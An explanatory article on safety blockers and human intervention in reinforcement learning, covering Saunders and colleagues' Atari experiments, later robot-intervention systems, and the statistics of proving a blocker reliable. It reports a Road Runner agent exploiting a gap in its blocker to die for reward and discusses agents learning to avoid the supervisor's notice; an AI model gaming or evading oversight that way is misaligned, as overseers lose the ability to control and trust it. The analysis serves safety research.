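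A reusable blocker would let a developer change the agent without collecting new vetoes. Saunders and colleagues tested the Pong blocker on A3C agents with different network designs and settings, and on Double DQN agents, which use a different learning algorithm. The blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe, and all of the agents still mastered the game.

They also tested the blocker on an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and the blocker stopped it every time. This was the most demanding test because such an agent should keep trying to enter the zone. An ordinary trained agent rarely approaches it, so even ten million frames give the blocker few chances to fail.

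The draft in Evans's slides describes what the blocker had learned. The supervisors had never let the paddle come closer to the zone than a distance of 20, so the training data had no examples below that. The blocker vetoed downward moves just above 20 and very few beyond 23, which left the agent free to use the rest of the screen. Below 20, it still vetoed every downward move, although its scores fell as the paddle moved further from the distances in the training data. It also needlessly vetoed most upward moves there, which would have taken the paddle back to safety.

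So the blocker generalised beyond its data, but Pong made this easy. The paddle moves along a single line and can enter the zone only by moving down across the same boundary. An agent that seeks the zone can't find an unusual way in, and a simple rule about the paddle's height is enough to stop it.

### A reward for dying in Road Runner

Road Runner lacks such a boundary, since the bird can meet the coyote in many parts of the screen. The game also rewards the agent for finding gaps in the blocker's coverage. A player who dies at the right moment on Level 1 repeats part of that level, and an agent that has not yet mastered Level 2 scores more points that way than by moving on. Learning agents were already known to exploit this by dying repeatedly to increase their score.

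An error by the blocker therefore does more harm than in Pong. The blocker stops the fatal moves it recognises and penalises the agent for them. If it misses one, the agent dies but receives no penalty and collects the extra points, so training makes that move more likely. The agent needs no information about the blocker for this to happen, because random exploration will eventually find an unblocked way to die.

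The first blocker tested at length kept deaths very low early in training. The death rate rose briefly a few times, but reward fell each time, so these deaths were ordinary failures. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die that increased its reward. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until the coyote killed it. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no supervision. It averaged 0.002 per frame over training.

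Saunders and colleagues suspected that the blocker misjudged this position because it looks different from the rest of the screen. An even earlier blocker had failed on other unusual positions. If the agent never visited the corner under supervision, the held-out frames could not have revealed the problem.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the blocker and found mistakes in the labels. They searched for these partly by looking at frames where the blocker's output differed from the human label, since either could be wrong. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and trained the blocker again, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

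The size of the improvement raises doubts about the original explanation. If the corner was unfamiliar to the blocker, correcting old labels should not have helped much, because it added no new frames. Perhaps the wrong labels had made the blocker worse at telling safe moves from fatal ones everywhere, and the agent happened to find the corner first. Or the second agent may never have tried the corner. The study reports neither how many labels were wrong nor how the corrected blocker scored that position, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

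A few labelling mistakes could plausibly have had a large effect on the classifier. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, the researchers gave the catastrophic examples as a group the same weight as the harmless ones. If one frame in 166 were catastrophic, as in Pong, each catastrophic example would count as much as 165 harmless ones. A harmless frame labelled catastrophic would then have a strong influence on the classifier, while a catastrophic frame labelled harmless would lose nearly all its influence.

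The researchers could make this correction because deaths in a video game do no harm. They watched recordings of the agent dying, fixed the blocker and started again. At 0.002 deaths per frame, a million frames contain 2,000 deaths. In an environment where a single death is unacceptable, the developer would have to find such a gap in the blocker before the agent did.

### Catastrophes that the supervisor never sees

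In all three games, the agent could cause the catastrophe from the start, so the supervisor saw many examples within hours. Saunders and colleagues estimate that waiting for the agent to reach Level 2 of Road Runner would have increased the human labour by orders of magnitude. They also concluded that the method would be impractical for games whose dangers appear later, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

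Even early catastrophes can be missing from the log, because vetoes change what the agent does. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. Once the supervisor had penalised it for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier for many games, so the log contained almost no examples of shots at the middle or right barrier. Collecting enough of them would have taken an estimated 70 hours.

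The researchers solved this by starting some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. After the supervised phase, they started games from the normal position again. This worked because they knew where the missing catastrophes were and could place the agent next to them. In Road Runner, they did not know that the top right corner needed examples.

The blockers were also very small. The one for Pong had two convolutional layers of four filters each (a filter detects one visual pattern), followed by two layers of ten units. The other two had four convolutional layers of 16 filters and two layers of 20 units. The published dimensions of these two imply roughly 20,000 adjustable weights each. By comparison, *StepSafe* (2026), a project on when to stop an agent, includes experiments with monitors built from a four-billion-parameter language model. A larger network might have handled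 the Road Runner corner correctly, but it would not have corrected the labels.

The 2018 abstract covers Pong and Space Invaders but not Road Runner. It estimates that four hours of labelling in Space Invaders replaced 125 hours of continuous supervision, and concludes that the approach allows "high standards of safety" without constant human supervision. It mentions that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, but not that an agent had exploited such a change.

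Saunders later said in *Q&A with William Saunders* that he would rather train the blocker before the agent starts learning, or have the system ask for feedback only in novel situations. He still thought the experiments illustrated the useful principle that it is often easier to check whether an action is safe than to specify the best one.

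## Later ways of learning when to intervene

An agent keeps changing after a blocker takes over, so the situations that the blocker must classify also change. Researchers have tried going back to the supervisor for new labels, using a learned model to predict where an action will lead, and training the agent itself to need fewer interventions. In robot experiments published in 2026, automated systems took over most of the corrections that people used to make. Most of those corrections rescued robots that were making no progress.

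### Why a blocker can pass its test and fail later

A test on held-out log entries measures the blocker's miss rate for the mix of situations in that log. The mix the blocker encounters can change afterwards for three reasons.

1. The agent improves and reaches new places. A driving agent that could once manage only empty streets may start to reach busy junctions, which the log doesn't contain.
2. The developer puts a different agent under the same blocker. The new agent may favour actions that the old one rarely proposed.
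3. Reward draws the agent towards whatever the blocker misjudges, as happened in Road Runner.

When the agent improves or the developer replaces it, the change is unrelated to the blocker's errors, so the new situations may be no harder to classify than the old ones. The Pong blocker, for example, worked for every agent that Saunders and colleagues tried. The danger is greater when the blocker's errors earn the agent reward, because training then moves the agent towards them.

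Suppose catastrophic actions can happen in an open area or in a corner. In the log, 999 of every 1,000 catastrophic proposals came from the open area, where the blocker misses none, and one came from the corner, where it misses all of them. Its average miss rate is therefore 0.1%. A held-out set of 1,000 catastrophic proposals would have a 37% chance of containing no corner cases, and the blocker would then get a perfect score.

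How much worse the miss rate can become depends on how far the agent's behaviour moves. Let $q_r$ be the share of catastrophic proposals that came from region $r$ in the log, $q'_r$ the share that comes from it later, and $m_r$ the blocker's miss rate there. Then

$$\sum_r q'_r m_r \;\le\; \left(\max_r \frac{q'_r}{q_r}\right) \sum_r q_r m_r .$$

If no region's share of the catastrophic proposals more than doubles, the miss rate can at most double, to 0.2%. But an agent that earns reward for catastrophic actions in the corner may eventually make all its catastrophic proposals there. The corner's share then rises a thousandfold, and the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 100%.

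The number of catastrophic proposals can also rise. At 100 per million frames, a blocker with a miss rate of 0.1% lets one through every ten million frames. If the agent learned to make 5,000 per million frames in the corner, all 5,000 would take effect, even though the blocker and its test score had not changed.

### Labelling the agent's current behaviour

Saunders and colleagues suggested several phases of human supervision instead of one. When the agent's behaviour begins to change, the person returns to label a new batch of actions, and the engineer retrains the blocker on both the old and new labels.

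Some evidence for this idea comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, trained a simulated drone to fly between walls and buckets. They compared two ways of collecting a million labelled frames. In ordinary supervised learning, the policy learned from flights flown by the expert. In DAgger, an older method, the policy flew the drone while the system recorded what the expert would have done. The researchers retrained the DAgger policy after every 50,000 frames. On ten new layouts, the policy trained on the expert's flights crashed 40% of the time and the DAgger policy 24%.

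Both policies had the same number of labels, so labels on the learner's own behaviour seem more useful. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers tested the supervised policy only once, and its 40% crash rate comes from four crashes in ten flights. DAgger also lets an unfinished policy fly, and in the real world a supervisor could allow that only if they could veto its actions.

Repeated phases work best against gradual change. They also suit a change of agent, since the developer knows when it happens and can schedule a phase for it. They are weaker when the agent suddenly discovers a rewarding gap in the blocker, as happened in Road Runner after 16 million frames. If a person had labelled 20,000 frames out of every million, at the 0.8 seconds per frame that Pong required, they would have spent about 71 hours labelling 2% of those 16 million frames. If the agent had found the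 gap just after a phase ended, it could have played another 980,000 frames before the person returned. At the death rate of an unsupervised agent, it would have died about 4,900 times in those frames.

### Looking several steps ahead

A learned model of the environment can reduce real mistakes, because the agent can try actions in the model first. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) added such a model to the 2017 scheme. The agents had to cross small grid worlds without stepping into fire or water. A planner generated random sequences of actions, used the model to predict the reward of each, and carried out the first action of the best sequence. A model-free agent then started from the planner's successful episodes and continued learning. A person vetoed dangerous actions for up to 1,000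 steps, then a blocker took over.

In the water world, Island Navigation, the agents caused the following numbers of catastrophes during training.

| Agent | Without a blocker | With a blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free only | 188 | 157 |
| With a learned model | 100 | 22 |

These totals are hard to reconcile with the blockers' test scores. After 1,000 labelled steps, the blocker trained on the model-free agent's data caught 96% of the dangerous actions in a held-out test, and the one trained on the planner's data caught 100%. A blocker that missed 4% of 188 attempts would have let through about eight, yet the model-free agent with a blocker caused 157 catastrophes. The perfect score may have been partly luck, because the same kind of blocker scored 100% after 500 labelled steps and only 92% after 750. Prakash and colleagues believe the planner produced better training data because it explored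 more randomly.

Their blocker still considered only the current action, so it could not anticipate a catastrophe that had to be prevented earlier. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, solved this by also applying the blocker to predicted future steps. Their system trains four blockers on the same labels, with different starting weights and data orders, and several models of the environment. Before each action, it simulates the next $C$ steps of the agent's current policy in every model. The blockers score each simulated step, and the system takes the highest average score along the way:

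$$p = \max_{1 \le c \le C} \; \operatorname{mean}_{i,j} \; B_i\!\left(s^{j}_{c-1},\, a^{j}_{c-1},\, s^{j}_{c}\right),$$

where $B_i$ is the score from blocker $i$, $s^j_c$ is the state that model $j$ predicts after $c$ steps, and $a^j_{c-1}$ is the action that leads to it. If $p$ reaches a threshold, a planner replaces the present action. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that earns reward and keeps away from danger, carries out the first one, and lets the system check again.

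One of the five simulated tasks shows why look-ahead is useful. A puck moves at up to 0.025 units per step but can change its speed by only 0.002 per step, so it needs 13 steps to stop from full speed. A blocker that waits until the puck is about to touch the obstacle is 12 steps too late. In another version of the task, the puck can stop in one step. Xu and colleagues found that a blocker without look-ahead protected this agile puck but failed with the slow-braking one, a jointed arm, and a four-legged walker on two courses. With look-ahead, catastrophes fell to almost zero in both puck tasks and became much less frequent in the others.

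The supervisor only had to label contact with the obstacle, which took about 0.1 seconds per label and three to five hours per task. The models predicted which earlier actions would lead to contact. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of look-ahead, because the full system also penalised the agent for approaching danger and encouraged it to explore. Someone also has to choose how many steps to simulate, which requires some knowledge of the task.

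The system averages the scores of its four blockers, so it does less to handle distribution shift than an ensemble could. If three blockers score an action 0.05 and the fourth scores it 0.9, the average is about 0.26, and a threshold of 0.5 would let the action through. A more cautious system could use the highest score, or treat disagreement among the blockers as a sign that the situation is novel.

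The exploration bonus could make the problem worse. It rewards the agent for visiting places where the models' predictions differ, and shrinks only where the blockers predict danger. The agent would therefore receive almost the full bonus for visiting an unfamiliar place that the blockers wrongly classify as safe. Xu and colleagues did not test their system with an agent that gained reward from the blockers' mistakes.

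### Agents that need fewer interventions

Wang and colleagues kept the supervisor and trained the agent to need them less. Their drone loses 5 points of reward for every step on which the expert takes control, which teaches it to avoid situations that lead to intervention. It also learns to copy the expert's corrections, so that it can handle those situations if they occur anyway.

Both parts were necessary. When the researchers removed the expert and flew the drone through the ten test layouts, a drone trained with both parts never crashed. One trained with only the penalty crashed 42% of the time, compared with 22.5% for one that had experienced collisions during ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent can therefore do well under supervision because it rarely enters danger, and still not know how to get out of it.

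The "expert" in these simulations was a program. A classifier trained on 50,000 frames of human supervision decided when to intervene, and a planner with a map of the obstacles supplied the corrections. The program prevented about 95% of collisions. The other 5% still happened during training, but the researchers discarded those episodes so that the drone would learn from interventions alone. The classifier missed some of these collisions even though it received the exact positions of nearby obstacles, which a camera-based blocker would have to infer.

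In the real trials, a 1.6 kg drone flew among foam-board pillars while a person watched with a remote control. The share of steps under human control fell during training but stayed higher than in simulation, where it dropped below 1%. The researchers blamed noisy sensors and a delay of up to 0.4 seconds. They considered it too dangerous to remove the person, so the crash-free result comes only from simulation.

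These experiments did not examine another weakness of penalising each intervention, which is that the penalty applies only when the supervisor notices the danger. An agent could therefore reduce its penalties by avoiding danger or by escaping the supervisor's notice. If risky actions earn more reward, training may favour those that the supervisor tends to miss.

### Automating the corrections to a robot arm

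Much recent robot work builds on HIL-SERL, a method in which a person watches a robot arm practise a task and takes over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. The learning algorithm then trains on both the corrections and the robot's own attempts. Three systems published in 2026 automate most of what the person does.

Liu and colleagues' system, AutoSERL, guides a robot arm back towards a single demonstrated path. They first listed the situations in which people intervene: the arm hovers around one spot, mistaken value estimates drive it away from its target, it is about to hit an obstacle, or it is stuck against the object it should handle. If the arm makes almost no progress near the object for 20 steps, AutoSERL moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the arm completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, AutoSERL stops intervening.

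After 8 to 45 minutes of training, the arm succeeded in 50 out of 50 unassisted trials on each of six tasks, such as plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer. Without interventions during training, the same learning algorithm succeeded in 20 out of 50 trials on the USB task, 6 out of 50 on hanging up a correction tape, and none on the other four. People gave the demonstration and also labelled the successes during training.

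Without the rule for freeing a stuck arm, the guidance led the arm into positions it could not escape, and the policy learned less well than it did with no interventions. On the drawer task, guidance that never switched off eventually reduced performance because the policy came to depend on it.

Fixed geometric rules cannot cover every way of failing. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, instead trained a model to estimate from camera images how close the arm is to completing its task. The estimate $V_t$ runs from 0 to 1. The system intervenes when recent progress is too slow, which it measures as

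$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i \left(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\right),$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in the estimate from one step to the next. If the estimate has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps, $R_t$ is about 0.02. If it has risen to 0.3 by 0.01 per step, $R_t$ is about −0.02. A positive value triggers an intervention. The system then searches its memory for a similar past difficulty, finds a better state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the arm towards that state.

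Deng and colleagues tested UniIntervene on picking out an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. People controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, which is the 57% reduction the researchers report. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, and the 8.6% improvement they report is relative. Each task had 20 trials, so there were 88 successes out of 100 instead of 81, a difference that chance could easily produce.

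The researchers also tried a rival system with a classifier trained to predict failures from images, and it performed poorly when failures were hard to see. On the memory module, its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 0.33 out of 1. In another test, they removed UniIntervene's memory of better states. The robot's average success rate on two tasks fell from 95% to 85% because the corrections became worse, but the score for choosing when to intervene didn't change, since the offline tests measured only timing.

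AutoSERL and UniIntervene fix their rules for intervening before the agent starts learning, so the rules can become unsuitable as the agent improves. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the intervention system learns alongside the agent. A scheduler repeatedly chooses between the agent's own policy, a controller that follows a demonstration, and a program with explicit steps for the task, such as opening the gripper and trying again. The scheduler learns from the task's reward, minus a penalty for using assistance. From time to time, the system withholds automated help to test the agent alone, and it lengthens these periods when the agent does well.

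As the agent improved, the scheduler gave it more control. On a ring-moving task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from zero to 88%. Lin and colleagues compared all three automated systems with HIL-SERL on five tasks.

| Method | What decides when to intervene | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A person | 83.67% | 54.03% |
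| AutoSERL | Fixed geometric rules | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | A progress model trained beforehand | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | A scheduler that learns during training | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL did worse here than in its designers' tests. In one trial, the gripper closed without picking up the ring, and AutoSERL guided the empty gripper along the rest of the demonstrated path. UniIntervene no longer had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL, but it still needed far less human control.

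UniIntervene++ saved human effort by providing more automated help. People or programs controlled 56% of its training steps, about the same as the human share under HIL-SERL. Most of the benefit came from the task program. Without it, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks tested. Replacing the learned scheduler with random choices in fixed proportions reduced success only from 88% to 75% on the ring task and from 85% to 80% on towel folding. Learning when to intervene therefore helped, but less than having a good correction to make. Building the task program also takes work, which the figures for human control don't include.

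A scheduler that keeps learning may adapt to changes in the agent better than a frozen blocker, but unlike a frozen blocker, it can forget what it has learned.

### Slow exploration or catastrophe

Deng and colleagues conclude that the main burden of training robots under human supervision is "slow, unproductive exploration", not catastrophic failure. This is well supported as a claim about the operator's work on these tasks. Most of the situations in Liu and colleagues' list involve a lack of progress. Lin and colleagues report that people took over from UniIntervene++ mainly early in training, when the agent might enter unsafe states. These takeovers made up 0.77% of the steps, about one-seventieth of the share that people controlled under HIL-SERL.

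The claim does not extend to tasks where accidents are serious. If a robot drops a ring or folds a towel badly, it can usually try again, so a study of such tasks was very unlikely to find that catastrophes were the main problem. UniIntervene also does not measure danger. If an arm moved quickly towards its target past somebody's hand, the progress estimate would rise and nothing would trigger an intervention. Deng and colleagues say that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

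Both studies measured success rates and the share of steps under human control, and neither measure would reveal a rare danger. If an arm made one dangerous movement in every 10,000 steps, the longest UniIntervene++ run, at 82,000 steps, would contain about eight. Having a person take over for one step each time would raise the share of steps under human control by only 0.01 percentage points, and the share would not rise if nobody intervened. The success rate would not reflect dangerous movements during training either, because the researchers measured it afterwards.

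The share of steps under human control is also an uncertain measure of labour. On the whiteboard task, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of the steps in Deng and colleagues' study and 63.1% in Lin and colleagues', although the two teams overlap and used the same model of robot arm. The measure also leaves out the time people spend watching. UniIntervene++ relies on human takeover as its last safeguard, so someone has to stay ready throughout a run of 29 to 131 minutes but controls less than 1% of it. That person's attention is likely to lapse with so little to do.

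To find out whether an automated system can replace the person as a safeguard, researchers would have to count the dangerous movements each lets through. They would probably also have to put hazards in the robot's way, since ordinary training runs contain so few.

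## How rare actions raise the cost of labels and of proof

If an agent proposes one catastrophic action in every 100,000, a supervisor has to view about 100,000 actions to label one example. A blocker needs many such examples to learn from, and its developer may need many more to show that it works. Because catastrophic actions are so rare, most of the actions a blocker stops are harmless. Researchers have therefore tried to produce dangerous cases on purpose. This takes much less human effort, but the produced cases may not resemble the real ones.

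### The price of a training set

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's labour from three quantities. Let $t$ be the average time the supervisor needs to judge one observation, $N$ the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and $\rho$ the rarity ratio, which is the number of observations the supervisor views for each catastrophic one. To collect $N$ catastrophic examples, the supervisor has to view $\rho N$ observations, so the total time is

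$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The ratio of 166 was low because a fresh agent often tried to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken about 111 days of continuous watching. Each catastrophic example takes a little over two minutes at the first ratio and 22 hours at the second. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, the least that Saunders and colleagues think possible, collecting all 120 examples at the higher ratio would have taken 14 days.

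Supervision can also take a lot of human time because the agent reaches catastrophes late. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the catastrophe might be walking off a ledge and dying. Saunders and colleagues estimate that 2017 algorithms could need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. At the pace of the Pong supervisor, watching them would take two and a half years.

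### Why a careful agent costs more

A better learning algorithm can either reduce or increase the supervisor's labour. In Montezuma's Revenge, a faster learner would reach the distant rooms sooner, so the supervisor would wait less. In Pong, however, it would stop proposing catastrophic actions sooner, so the supervisor would collect fewer examples per hour. This makes it harder to build a blocker for a safer agent. The developer may still want one, because caution learned in a similar environment may not transfer to the new one.

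Catastrophic actions become rare partly because the supervisor's vetoes come with penalties. A developer could withhold the penalties while collecting labels, so that the agent has less reason to change. The developer could also start again with a fresh agent whenever the old one becomes careful, since one fresh Pong agent supplied 120 examples in about 20,000 frames. But both solutions produce beginners' mistakes, which may look different from the few catastrophic actions that a skilled agent proposes.

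### Training a blocker and proving it reliable

The 120 examples were enough to train the Pong blocker because the catastrophe was so simple. The number needed to prove a blocker reliable depends on the miss rate that the developer wants to rule out, not on how simple the catastrophe is.

Suppose a blocker misses a share $m$ of catastrophic actions. The probability that it catches all of $n$ independent test cases is $(1-m)^n$. If this probability is below 5%, a clean result is good evidence that the true miss rate is lower than $m$. The boundary is where

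$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-m) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $m$, $\ln(1-m)$ is approximately $-m$, so $m \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no misses occur in $n$ cases, the miss rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

A test with no misses on 120 catastrophic cases therefore shows only that the miss rate is below 2.5%. This bound assumes that the developer tested on all 120 and trained on other cases. If the developer trained on four-fifths of the 120 and tested on the remaining 24, a test with no misses would show only that the miss rate is below about 12%.

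Drug regulators use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age group. For a blocker, a subgroup could be one part of the environment, such as a corner of the screen. If only three of the 120 cases came from that corner, a blocker that misses 63% of catastrophic actions there would still have a 5% chance of catching all three.

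The cases must also be independent. When a paddle moves towards the forbidden zone, the log may contain six nearly identical frames, and a blocker that recognises one will probably recognise them all. If the 120 frames came from 20 such approaches, they would be little more evidence than 20 cases, for which the bound is about 14%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found a similar difficulty in published evaluations by AI developers that reported zero or nearly zero events. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Another counted tasks, each of which the model had attempted up to 30 times. Neither count can be used directly as $n$ in the formula, and a reported rate of 0% with no denominator gives no bound.

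A test can also find no problem because it was too short for the event to occur. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), researchers made a software tool fail at random at set rates. The three lowest were one use in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in 10,000. The 90 tests at these rates had at most 50 trials each, and none contained a failure. At one in 1,000, a test of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures.

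### What one long run requires

In a training run of 100 million frames, an agent that proposes one catastrophic action per 100,000 frames, as the skilled Pong agent did, will make about 1,000 such proposals. To expect fewer than one catastrophe, the developer needs a blocker that misses less than 0.1% of them. Showing this takes about 3,000 test cases without a miss, by the rule of three. The table converts both requirements into uninterrupted watching time at 0.8 seconds per frame.

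| Purpose | Catastrophic examples | Time at $\rho = 166$ | Time at $\rho = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the Pong blocker | 120 | 4.4 hours | 111 days |
| Showing a miss rate below 0.1% | 3,000 | 111 hours | 7.6 years |

At eight hours a day, the 7.6 years become about 23. The standard is still modest, because with a miss rate of exactly 0.1%, the run would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. A 95% chance of none would require a miss rate of about 0.005%, and showing that would take nearly 60,000 cases without a miss.

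A supervisor would need only two and a half years to watch the run itself, so the proof costs three times as much as the labour it is supposed to save. This holds at any level of rarity. Suppose the test has $T$ frames, the run has $R$, and catastrophic proposals are equally common in both. The test contains $T/\rho$ catastrophic cases, so a clean result bounds the miss rate at $3\rho/T$. The run contains $R/\rho$ proposals, and the bound on the expected number of misses is

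$$\frac{R}{\rho} \times \frac{3\rho}{T} = \frac{3R}{T}.$$

If dangerous cases are equally common in the test and the run, their rarity cancels out of the bound, and the test has to be three times as long as the run to bring the bound down to one. Reusing the blocker in further runs doesn't help, because each run adds catastrophic proposals that the blocker has to catch. The proof takes less human work than full supervision only if dangerous cases are more common in the test than in the run.

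The same arithmetic applies to testing cars on the road. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) consider a company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, its cars would have to complete 300 million miles without an accident. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary distance, even under aggressive assumptions about testing, and concluded that the industry would need other methods of testing.

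*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states as a theorem that, for any fixed limit on the number of independent trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm provides no useful evidence of safety. The rate depends on what the evaluator counts as harm, so a developer could also count near misses, such as every time the Pong paddle comes within a short distance of the zone. Near misses are more frequent, so a test of the same length gives more information about them, but the bound then applies to near misses and gives less information about how often one turns into a catastrophe. The theorem assumes independent trials at a fixed rate and leaves open how much a search that adapts to earlier results could achieve.

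### Most blocks are false when danger is rare

The rarity of dangerous actions also affects a blocker after it takes over from a human supervisor. One classifier that approves actions in place of a person has a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions contain 100 dangerous ones. The classifier would stop 83 of these and miss 17. It would also block about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions. The next table shows how these results change with the share of dangerous actions for the same classifier.

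| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions in a million | True blocks | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 4,000 | 0.02% |

In the middle row, only one block in 49 is justified, even though the false-block rate is just 0.4%. A person who reviews the blocks will probably start approving dangerous actions because of the prevalence effect.

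Reviewing blocks is still a quick way to find dangerous examples. At 0.8 seconds each, a person could check all 4,083 blocks in under an hour, whereas checking a million actions would take more than nine days. But the dangerous examples found this way are ones the classifier already recognises. The 17 it missed are among the 996,000 actions it let through, or about one in 59,000, so a person checking those actions at random would need about 13 hours to find each one. Correcting the false blocks may teach the classifier to block fewer safe actions, but it provides no information about the dangerous actions it misses.

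### How far produced examples can stand in for real ones

If half of the test cases were catastrophic, a supervisor could view enough cases for the 3,000-case proof in 80 minutes. This would save so much time that it is worth working out exactly what the proof would show.

Let $u$ be the share of real catastrophic actions that belong to kinds missing from the produced set, and $m$ the blocker's miss rate on the kinds that the set does contain. If the contained kinds appear in realistic proportions and the blocker misses everything else, then

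$$m_{\text{real}} = (1-u)\,m + u.$$

With 3,000 produced cases and no misses, $m$ is below 0.1%. If 1% of real catastrophic actions are of a missing kind, the real miss rate could still be 1.1%, and the long run above would contain 11 catastrophes where the developer expected at most one. To keep the total below 0.1%, $u$ must also be below 0.1%. The only purely statistical way to show that it is would be to collect about 3,000 real catastrophic actions and find none of a missing kind, which is what the developer wanted to avoid.

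The developer therefore needs some other reason to think that the produced cases cover the real ones. In Pong, the reason is that the paddle can enter the zone only from above, but no similar argument applies to Road Runner. Each method below makes dangerous cases more common in its own way and relies on its own assumption about coverage.

### Searching for failures

Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes, either by exploring aggressively at first or by practising in a simulation. If one proposed action in ten were catastrophic, collecting 120 catastrophic examples would take 16 minutes of labelling.

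Uesato and colleagues developed a systematic search for situations in which a trained agent fails. They tested it on a simulated racing car, where any collision with a wall was a failure, and on a simulated human body that had to stay standing. A typical body controller fell once in 110,000 episodes, after training for 300,000. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of revealing a fall. A developer who tested the controller for as long as it had trained could therefore see no falls and conclude that it never fell.

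A classifier can't learn to predict failures from an agent that almost never fails. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation, using records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell often.

1. Draw a large number of starting situations from the environment's normal distribution.
2. Run the agent only in the situation with the highest predicted probability of failure.
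3. If it succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the search to find a collision, and 3,100 times as many to find a fall. For the body controller, the search cut the expected time to find a fall from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which reran the situations that had caused failures during training, was often faster than random testing but sometimes found no failures, because an agent can learn to handle those situations and still fail in others.

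A search finds failures far more often than they would normally occur, so the raw count exaggerates the risk. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance weights. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of a starting situation $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability with which the search picks it, they estimate the failure rate from $n$ episodes as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

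where $c_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For example, if the search picks a sharp bend 50 times as often as it normally occurs, each crash there counts as one-fiftieth of a crash. With 95% confidence, this method estimated the controller's failure rate to within a factor of three after 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

The failures found in these experiments were real failures of the finished agent, in situations that it could have met anyway. But the method could miss some failures, because it assumes that weaker agents fail in related ways. A failure that appears only in a skilled agent could get a low predicted probability, and the search would rarely try it. The later exploit in Road Runner may be of this kind, since the agent found it only after 16 million frames. The researchers reduced the problem for the body controller with a predictor that gives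 higher scores to unfamiliar situations. They also suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the number of tests.

The search also has to let the agent fail. Outside a simulator, a developer would need a setting in which failure does little harm.

### Labels on imagined behaviour

With a learned model of the environment, people can label catastrophes that never take place. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this called ReQueST. The system first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then generates imaginary sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The system uses these labels to train a reward model, which predicts the labels of new steps and guides the agent.

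The system looks for four kinds of sequence. Some maximise the disagreement among several copies of the reward model, and others differ as much as possible from those already labelled. Sequences with the highest predicted reward reveal behaviour that the model wrongly considers good, while those with the lowest predicted reward add examples of danger. In each case, the system chooses the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

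$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the label would be and $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the sequence under the learned model. The constant $\lambda$ therefore controls how closely the imagined cases must resemble real ones.

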